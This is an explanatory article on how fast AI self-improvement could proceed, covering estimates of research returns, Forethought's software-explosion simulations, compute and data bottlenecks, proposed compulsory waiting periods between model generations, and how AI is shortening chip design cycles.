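| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

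They then allowed for a threefold error in either direction, which gives *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance of exceeding 1.

The final figure depends heavily on the first adjustment, which is based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Without this adjustment, the final figure would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Forethought also gives an estimate of *r* that counts only the cost of running models. That estimate is between 1 and 2, but it leaves out the last three adjustments, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

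Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% interval extends below 1 in two of the fields. From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would speed up progress tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

The estimate of a year and a half also depends on λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. The average λ is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. This is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers partly repeat one another's work. With Forethought's λ of 0.6 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. Chan and colleagues list several reasons why *r* could be higher or lower. For instance, the supply of chips grew rapidly during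 the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips.

### Simulating a software explosion

The Forethought simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Its first input is how much this initially speeds up software progress. In the Jones-type model with a fixed supply of chips, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold, and making them 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold, for a total speedup of about 15-fold. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers were between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

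The simulation draws its four inputs at random from these ranges, many times over:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of AI progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace for each doubling of researchers working in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

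It also assumes that software efficiency used to double every three months and that software accounted for half of all AI progress. Since the supply of chips stays fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the earlier pace.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. For scale, it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT.

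The feedback loop affects these two figures less than one might expect. The right-hand column below shows the chances if software progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there, with no further acceleration and no limit. These chances depend only on the range for the initial speed-up.

| Progress and period | Forethought's simulation | Initial pace held constant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
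| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows down, so the headline figures depend mostly on a judgement about how much faster research would go on the first day of full automation. But the feedback loop has a large effect on the results for the shorter period, because progress can be very fast for a few months only if the pace keeps rising.

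Other forecasters disagree with these results in both directions. The median scenario of *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is faster than about 80% of the simulated explosions. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could continue beyond one order of magnitude of improvement. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their exact numbers, especially the distance to the limits of software, which involved much guesswork. When they modelled AI taking over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. They think this is because that version assumes a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

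### Retraining from scratch

In the basic simulation, every improvement takes effect immediately, as a better prompt would. In a March 2025 Forethought note on retraining, Davidson considers what happens if each new generation has to be trained first. He analyzes this in two ways and gets very different results.

The first answer is theoretical and starts from Davidson's rough estimate that software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If each generation also requires a training run, the whole cycle goes twice as fast only if the run takes half as long too. The developer can halve the run by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally smart model with half the computation, instead of a smarter model with the same computation. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

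Retraining always adds one doubling to the requirement, so it matters most in the fastest explosions. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would make it two. The figure of five assumes an *r* of about 2.5. With Forethought's later median of 1.2, the requirement rises from 20 doublings to 21, which makes little difference. Adding this correction to the simulation changed its results by no more than two percentage points.

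Davidson's second answer comes from a toy model, which starts with an AI that can do all AI research and took 100 days to train. Software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The developer uses half of its chips for research and half to keep training the same AI with better and better algorithms. At first the extra training adds little to the 100 days already done. After 60 days the algorithms are four times as efficient, but the AI's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold. By day 200 it has grown 13-fold.

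The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in the model:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the middle row, retraining lengthens the explosion from five months to sixteen, or to ten if training runs have already shortened to 30 days. Davidson concludes from such results that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training still takes about three months when it begins.

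The two answers differ mainly because they assume different things about what happens before full automation. In the theoretical analysis, training runs get shorter in proportion as research accelerates, so by the time software improves ten times as fast, a 100-day run takes ten days. In the toy model, full automation arrives suddenly, with research already ten times as fast but training runs still taking as long as before. The toy model also assigns all of the chips to research when there is no retraining, but only half when there is, so part of the delay probably comes from having less computing power for research.

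Events in 2026 partly support both the theoretical analysis and the toy model. AI has taken over research work gradually, as the theoretical analysis assumes, and METR found that the pace had doubled, not increased tenfold. But the analysis also implies that training runs should have become about half as long by now, and there is no public evidence that they have. If developers keep using every gain in efficiency to make models smarter, they could reach full automation with three-month training runs, in which case the toy model would be the better guide.

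### If training time has a minimum

In both analyses, software can become infinitely good because the effective length of training can shrink towards zero. By Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum length rules that out. A minimum is likely because training consists of many small updates to the model, each building on the last, and more chips can speed up each update only up to a point.

Suppose that a generation takes 12 months of research followed by three months of training, with no overlap between the two:

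| Speed-up of research | Training speeds up equally (months per cycle) | Training takes at least 1 month | Training always takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

If a cycle must take at least one month, the first tenfold speed-up of research still shortens it almost sevenfold. The next tenfold speed-up only halves it, and after that faster research can barely shorten it.

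Limits on efficiency would not prevent short training runs. Cutting a run from 100 days to one day uses up a hundredfold efficiency gain, or between six and seven doublings. Forethought's median estimate is that efficiency can improve by 11 orders of magnitude, which is more than 36 doublings.

How much a minimum would matter depends on how much each generation can improve on the last. Covering those 11 orders of magnitude in one year would require each model to be about 1.6 times as efficient as its predecessor with weekly generations, about 8 times with monthly generations, and about 560 times with three-month generations. At the recent pace, software improves by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. An explosion of that size within a year is therefore hard to imagine if every generation needs three months of training, unless most of the gains come from the shorter cycles. Davidson leaves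 this possibility open, since large enough improvements after pretraining could allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch.

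## What lengthens the software cycle: experiments, computing power, data and waiting rules

Even if training runs became much shorter, other things could slow the software loop. AI researchers need chips for their experiments and good data for training their successors. Some research tasks may remain too hard for them, and a law could bar a new model from helping to build its successor for a few months. Computing power is the most disputed of these factors, because estimates of its effect contradict each other.

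### Computing power for experiments

AI research combines labour, which AI can supply, with experiments, which use computing power. How far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more computing power per worker. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are *substitutes*, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and whichever is scarce eventually limits research. When σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

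The standard formula for research effort, *F*, with equal weights on computing power, *K*, and labour, *L*, is

*F* = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, and when σ is 0, it becomes the smaller of the two. The table shows what happens to research effort if AI labour grows while the stock of chips stays at 1:

| Labour (start = 1) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.89 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
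|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 7.3 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 | 16 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | about 325 | unlimited | unlimited |

With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. A cycle with 100 days of research would still need at least 50, the same limit Amdahl's law gives when half of the work can be sped up indefinitely. With a σ of 0.89, research could become hundreds of times as fast before reaching a cap. Labour and chips are complements in both cases, but the cap depends heavily on how strongly they complement each other.

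In the Jones-type model, σ also determines whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's share of research must exceed β. Forethought's simulation halves λ, which in effect assumes this case with a labour share of one half. If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a research staff of fixed size could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

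They estimated σ from the choices of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the laboratories responded by using far more computation per employee, computation and labor are probably substitutes. The basic calculation uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and gives a σ of 2.58.

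A second calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grew, testing a model of nearly that size took more chips, so the cost of a test rose faster than wages even though chips got cheaper. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs experiments and labor in fixed proportions.

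| Data used | σ for computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Both columns rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. A wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio wasn't constant, and nobody knows whether it was. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the second equation, so the result in the right-hand column depends only on how headcount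 moved with relative prices. The headcounts include sales and operations staff.

Hiring at AI laboratories gives another reason to doubt that research uses labour and experiments in fixed proportions. OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled their staff every year from 2022 to 2024, while under Whitfill and Wu's assumption the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run stayed constant. If experiments had been the scarce input and the proportions were fixed, the new employees would have added nothing. Either labour was the scarce input, in which case AI could speed up research for some time before experiments ran short, or the proportions are not fixed and σ is above zero.

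Researchers can also run more useful experiments on the same chips by choosing them better and by learning from smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size test, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant ability to extrapolate from small tests doesn't change their conclusions. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the cap would keep rising. With a σ of 0.5, ten times as many useful experiments would raise the cap from 2 to 20. Smaller experiments also tend to finish sooner, which shortens the cycle directly.

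AI systems that do research need chips to run, as experiments do. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the number of chips is fixed, each additional system doing research leaves less computing power for experiments.

Tom Davidson thinks that a software explosion would get past most bottlenecks, but he takes a lack of growth in training computing power more seriously. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he notes that some new algorithms work better in larger training runs. If algorithms would improve only half as fast without that growth, *r* would also be half as large, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Forethought's earlier median for *r* already includes a reduction for the lack of larger hardware, so it accounts for at least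 part of this effect.

Software progress may depend heavily on training runs getting larger. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of improvements in language models between 2012 and 2023. These improvements made training 6,930 times as efficient, but changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 for everything else. The scale-dependent changes would still help on today's chips, but it is unclear whether researchers could keep finding more of them if training runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run.

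Better data on past spending may not settle the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive and suggest experiments. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, and could make the test cheaper by using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

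### Data

Davidson divides the data problem into quantity, quality and coverage (whether the data include a given skill at all). He sees little difficulty with quantity, because better software needs less data to reach the same ability and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is harder to improve. Developers currently improve it by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods rely on skills people already have, so once AI surpasses the best human experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. It could do this by thinking about each example for a long time or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both take computing power, so a shortage of good data would partly become a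 shortage of chips.

AI's own discoveries create the coverage problem. Davidson expects that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will be faster and more numerous but will still need many more examples than a person to learn something new. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. No such material exists for a technique AI has just invented, so AI could match people on existing methods but fall behind them on new ones. It could write the missing material itself, but this takes extra work, which Davidson calls the "paradigm tax".

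Forethought concludes that both problems would slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration, because they make every improvement harder by about the same amount. If the first improvement takes 30 days and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the whole series lasts 150 days. If data problems make every improvement take 50% longer, the series lasts 225 days, but each improvement still takes 80% as long as the one before. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software explosion.

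The conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If the extra work grew by 30% with every step, progress would slow, with each step taking 4% longer than the one before. Davidson expects a constant handicap because every new technique starts without a literature and there is no stock of superhuman examples at any level. These reasons are sensible, but no one has measured how the difficulty changes above human level.

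The sceptics in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* expect longer delays. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience and rarely write down, such as designing experiments or running enormous computing clusters. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings before they could start training on them, and the first attempt would fail. Such delays could add several years.

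Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading laboratories, describes a similar limit today. To build tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions, the company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and good ones are scarce. He warns that anyone who tries to go too quickly will "just produce slop".

These objections apply mainly to the period before AI can do all AI research, and Davidson largely agrees with them for that period. He thinks data could significantly delay full automation if skills learned on one kind of task don't carry over to others. He expects the problem to shrink after automation, because the work AI needs to learn is done in the laboratory. AI systems could track where they fail at research and create training material for those tasks. The shortage of experts that McIntyre describes would also matter less once AI matched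 the experts.

The two sides disagree most about work outside the laboratory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, whose development followed a similar path but took decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. Davidson replies that although a trained network transfers badly to new tasks, a learning method transfers well, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go. He calculates that if a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from.

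The comparison with cars is a good argument for long cycles wherever AI has to learn from the physical world, but a weaker one for software research, where AI can run a test and read the result within the data centre.

### Capability and efficiency

In many models, including Forethought's, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates improvements in AI's *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from improvements in its *efficiency*, how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

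Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck, however cheap the rest become. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. This table applies Tadepalli's formula, with human researchers working alone producing 1:

| Share of tasks that AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | AI labour 1,000 times the human staff |
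|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 11 | about 960 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundred times more AI labour raises output by only about a third. If there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, output can't exceed 11 times what the human staff would produce alone, even if AI can do almost every task.

In the long run, the slower of the two improvements determines the overall rate of progress. Tadepalli measures each by its returns, much like *r*, and progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. The computing power needed for a given task has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency.

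The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, while the return for efficiency is barely above it.

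The estimates are highly uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In simulations that draw all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases, which Tadepalli stresses is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of cases, which is a firmer result. Even where acceleration occurs, it may be slow. With a return of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far raises the pace of progress by only about 5%.

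Tadepalli's result could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of them could prevent an explosion even if both returns were well above 1. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it doesn't cover the case where AI takes over all of them. And it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a more efficient one, although better judgement might matter more than anything else.

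AI may also speed up some parts of the software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary bursts of growth. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI improves only one. Even if AI made that process a thousand times as efficient, the whole run would still need about half as much computation. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new designs that developers have to train before they can judge them. Developers could therefore go through many quick cycles on the easy parts and then have to wait for the slow ones.

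### Compulsory waiting periods

Governments could also lengthen the cycle on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he recommended a period of 60 to 90 days in which a new frontier model may not help to improve future ones, so that people could study it before it started to shape its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and said it might extend the period. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment.

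A waiting period makes each generation longer, much like the delayed neutrons that made Fermi's reactor manageable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, but a control rod absorbs neutrons and so lowers the gain per generation.

The effect depends on how long the cycle was to begin with. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, the cycles would lengthen as follows:

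| Wait | 10-day cycle | 100-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 100 days |
| 14 days | 24 days (2.4 times as long) | 114 days (1.1 times) |
| 60 days | 70 days (7 times) | 160 days (1.6 times) |
| 90 days | 100 days (10 times) | 190 days (1.9 times) |

A rule requiring a 90-day wait in each cycle would lengthen a ten-day loop to 100 days. It would have a moderate effect while cycles take months and a very large one if they shrank to days, when people would most need the time. Because the rule sets a minimum generation time, it would also prevent singular growth, by Ord's theorem.

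The table shows the maximum effect of a wait, because the older model could keep working during it. Suppose the older model doubles the efficiency of AI software every 10 days and the new one could do it every 8. In a 60-day wait, the older model would achieve 6 doublings and the new one 7.5, so the developer would lose only 1.5 doublings, or 12 days of the new model's work. If the new model were ten times as fast as the old one, the developer would lose 54 doublings. A wait therefore mainly prevents acceleration and does little to slow the pace the developer has already reached.

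A rule about new models would also not stop developers from giving an approved model better prompts, tools or scaffolding, and those improvements have the shortest cycles. A developer might present one large advance as several small ones, each too small to trigger the wait. Anthropic's own rule exempts safety research, but a method that makes training more reliable can also make the next model more capable. A law would have to define when a modified model counts as new and which work counts as safety research.

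Another objection is that rivals may not wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that Chinese ones seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Suppose a laboratory with a six-month lead waits 60 days in each cycle, does no other work during the wait, and faces a rival that would otherwise move at the same speed. The rival would catch up in about 16 months if cycles took 100 days, but in about seven if they took 10 days, and Amodei designed the rule for fast cycles.

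A law would solve this problem among American companies, since it would bind all of them. Amodei wants to slow China down by other means. In his first essay on the subject, from September, he proposed limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and action against companies that train their own models on the outputs of American ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants the United States and other democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He rejects a full pause because an authoritarian state might get ahead, but he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and considers the lead larger than Amodei does.

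The plan might also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating only companies with many lawyers lets those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. This objection is weak against the waiting period, which holds back the companies with the strongest models and gives everyone else time to catch up, but better against the plan's audits and reports, which cost a small company proportionally more.

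Le Pogam also objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, and that Amodei ignores the problem of keeping its officials honest. Under the proposal, a qualified agency could extend the wait, so it could delay one company and not another. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting a maximum wait in advance.

Enforcement would be difficult because outsiders can't easily see what a model is doing inside a laboratory. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work there permanently with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz supports this but says the laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them.

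Ord proposes that laboratories report their generation times. This would be easier to carry out than a compulsory wait and would help to enforce one. He suggests separate figures for pretraining and the later reinforcement learning stage, because the two cycles differ so much in length. To be useful, a report would have to give the date each model began to help with research, including models the company never released. Ord also lists stronger restrictions, such as a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a month or a compulsory pause at certain capability levels.

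Such limits act on the gain rather than the generation time, which makes them harder to apply. Tadepalli calculates that lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion in the model, but estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. A regulator can check dates much more reliably, and could use them to work out whether a 60-day wait would make a laboratory's cycle 1.6 times as long or seven times as long.

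## How long a cycle of chip design takes

In the chip technology loop, better AI designs better chips, which then train and run better AI. One round takes roughly three years for an advanced chip. AI has started to shorten the design work, which is the longest part, but manufacturing the chip takes months no matter how quickly it was designed.

### From a design to a trained model

Design begins with the architecture, the plan of what the chip computes and how data moves through it. Engineers write this plan as code describing the circuits, then turn the circuits into a layout, a map of where every transistor and wire goes. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts design at 12 to 24 months for older manufacturing processes and 18 to 36 months for the most advanced. Sequoia has invested in a company that wants to speed up design, so it has a reason to make the process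 look slow. But Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives a similar figure of 18 to 24 months.

These figures presumably include verification, in which engineers simulate the design and check it against its specification. Engineers verify thoroughly because a mistake is very expensive to correct once a factory has started making the chip.

Engineers send the finished layout to the factory, a step called *tape-out*. The factory builds the chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For most layers, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, and removes or adds material where the pattern requires. An older 28-nanometre chip has 40 to 50 mask layers and a 5-nanometre chip may have 100, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, in Semiconductor Engineering,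 gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer. At that rate, the older chip would take 40 to 75 days and the newer one 100 to 150.

The first wafers provide test chips. If these work, the factory starts volume production, and the first wafers from that take another 100 to 150 days. Workers then package the chips and install them in a data centre, where training a leading model takes about three more months. The table adds up the steps in months, assuming that design currently takes 24 months and that packaging and installation take two.

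| Step | Present design time | Design in nine months | Design in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 24 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Test chips | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Production wafers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Packaging and installation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training a new model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 22 | about 13 |

Speeding up chip design a hundredfold makes the whole cycle less than three times as fast. The developer can skip the last step by running existing models on the new chips, which immediately provides more AI researchers, though not better ones.

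A better chip design also takes time to raise total computing power, because it improves only the chips made from then on. Suppose that a factory's monthly production equals 5% of the number of chips in use at the start. After six months of making chips twice as powerful as the old ones, total computing power is 1.6 times its starting level. With the old design it would have been 1.3 times, so the new design has provided only 23% more computing power than the old one would have.

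### New designs, new processes and new machines

The quickest kind of hardware improvement is a new chip design for an existing manufacturing process. Forethought notes that factories can often start printing such a design immediately.

A new process changes how the factory makes the transistors or wires, and engineers have to develop it by experiment. If this required ten complete passes through the factory, each depending on the results of the last, the passes alone would take about three to four years. Engineers can save time by testing many variants at once or running only the layers they want to study, but processing the wafers still takes time.

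Lithography machines, which project the patterns, take longer still to improve. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the previous type uses 193, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. Before chipmakers can use an improved machine, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the newest ones, has to build it, and the chipmakers have to install it in their factories. Ord gives developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet light as an example of a loop that could take decades.

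Chip design need not wait for the slower routes, because designers can go through several rounds on one manufacturing process, much as software developers can fine-tune one pretrained model several times. Forethought expects AI progress from the quicker improvements to later reduce the time the slower ones take.

### What AI already shortens

Google DeepMind's AlphaChip arranges the blocks of a chip on its surface, a task called floor planning. It cut this task from months to hours and helped design four generations of Google's AI chips, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. If floor planning took three months of a 24-month design, eliminating it would shorten the full 37-month round by about 8%. AlphaChip also improved the layout, in one case with a doughnut-shaped arrangement that surprised the engineers and worked better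 than theirs, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

AlphaChip's developers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to close the loop between AI and the chips it runs on. The company has raised $335 million, some of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. Engineers usually divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each one separately, whereas Ricursive's system works on the whole chip at once. The company trained a language model from scratch for its design platform and released a general-purpose version as *Ripple-65B Preview*. Peddie describes the company's pitch in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* as cutting design from years to weeks, but also reports critics' view that self-improving AI so far works only for narrow tasks.

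Goldie argues that if design took a week, companies could afford custom chips for many uses that don't justify one now. Faster design would then raise the gain per cycle as well as shortening the cycle, because a specialised chip can do its one job more efficiently. Cost would still limit the number of custom chips. Sequoia puts the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600 million to $650 million, with labour making up 50% to 70% of that. Even with free labour, each design would cost $180 million to $325 million.

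Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run AI models, is the clearest sign of a shorter design phase in a commercial chip. Huxiu reports that it reached tape-out in about nine months. It is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from AI, because an experienced chip company can also reuse circuits from earlier products.

The start-up Architect Labs has automated more of the process. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the company's AI went from a specification for an AI chip to a working prototype in two weeks, with no engineers involved in design, verification or programming. No factory could have made an advanced chip in that time, so the prototype presumably ran on reprogrammable hardware.

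People had chosen the architecture of that chip. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* described architecture as the engineers' job, but two months later Architect Labs published a processor whose architecture the company's AI had also devised. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) reports that the processor has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core on 25 test programs, 15 of which the company had held back until the final evaluation. The work ended with a layout file ready for a factory, so a manufactured chip may do better or worse. Frostbite is a general-purpose processor, and AI chips may gain less because their designers have already specialised them.

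Larger companies are automating the work more gradually. Synopsys, one of three companies that dominate chip design software, introduced a set of seven AI agents in September. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes agents for verification, layout and mask preparation, with engineers still approving the work. A rival, Empyrean, says its agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* warns that such savings are hard to compare because companies measure them differently. The agents also depend on older programs to simulate and check each proposal, so a faster agent still has to wait for those programs to finish unless it has more computing power to run them.

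### Faster fabrication

All of these savings are in design, while manufacturing has become slower. Semiconductor Engineering quotes Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, who says that chips now take much longer to make even though factories run better and have better tools. The number of steps has grown faster than the tools have improved.

Wafers spend most of their time in a factory waiting, according to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. A factory that let urgent wafers skip every queue could process them in less than half the usual time. If each pass took two months instead of four, the round with one week of design would shrink from 13 months to about nine. But other customers' chips would arrive later. A factory could also avoid queues by leaving machines idle, but it would then make fewer chips.

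Forethought thinks it conceivable that factories could eventually make chips in a day. A factory would then have to complete a layer of a 100-layer chip about every 14 minutes, around a hundred times as fast as now.

### Returns to hardware research

Progress in this loop accelerates only if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) base their initial estimate of *r* on past chip research, in which each doubling of all inputs produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They reduce *r* to about 3 because AI would supply only the thinking, which they assume makes up 60% of the inputs. They then double it to 6, because more computing power also allows larger training runs, which produce AIs that are better at research.

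They then lower *r* to about 4 to allow for the easier discoveries having already been made. They lower it again, by an amount they don't specify, because experts believe current chip technology is approaching its limits. They conclude that *r* is still comfortably above 1 and put the chance that this loop alone would accelerate at very roughly 65%, provided that regulation or other human obstacles don't slow it down.

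The estimate for hardware depends less on the adjustment for more capable AI than the one for software does. Without that adjustment, Forethought's *r* for software falls below 1, but the figure for hardware would still be about 2 before the last reduction.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold. This doesn't count against the estimate here, because the starting value of 5 already includes that rise. The effort also grew by only about 7% a year, and a workforce of AI researchers could easily grow faster than that.

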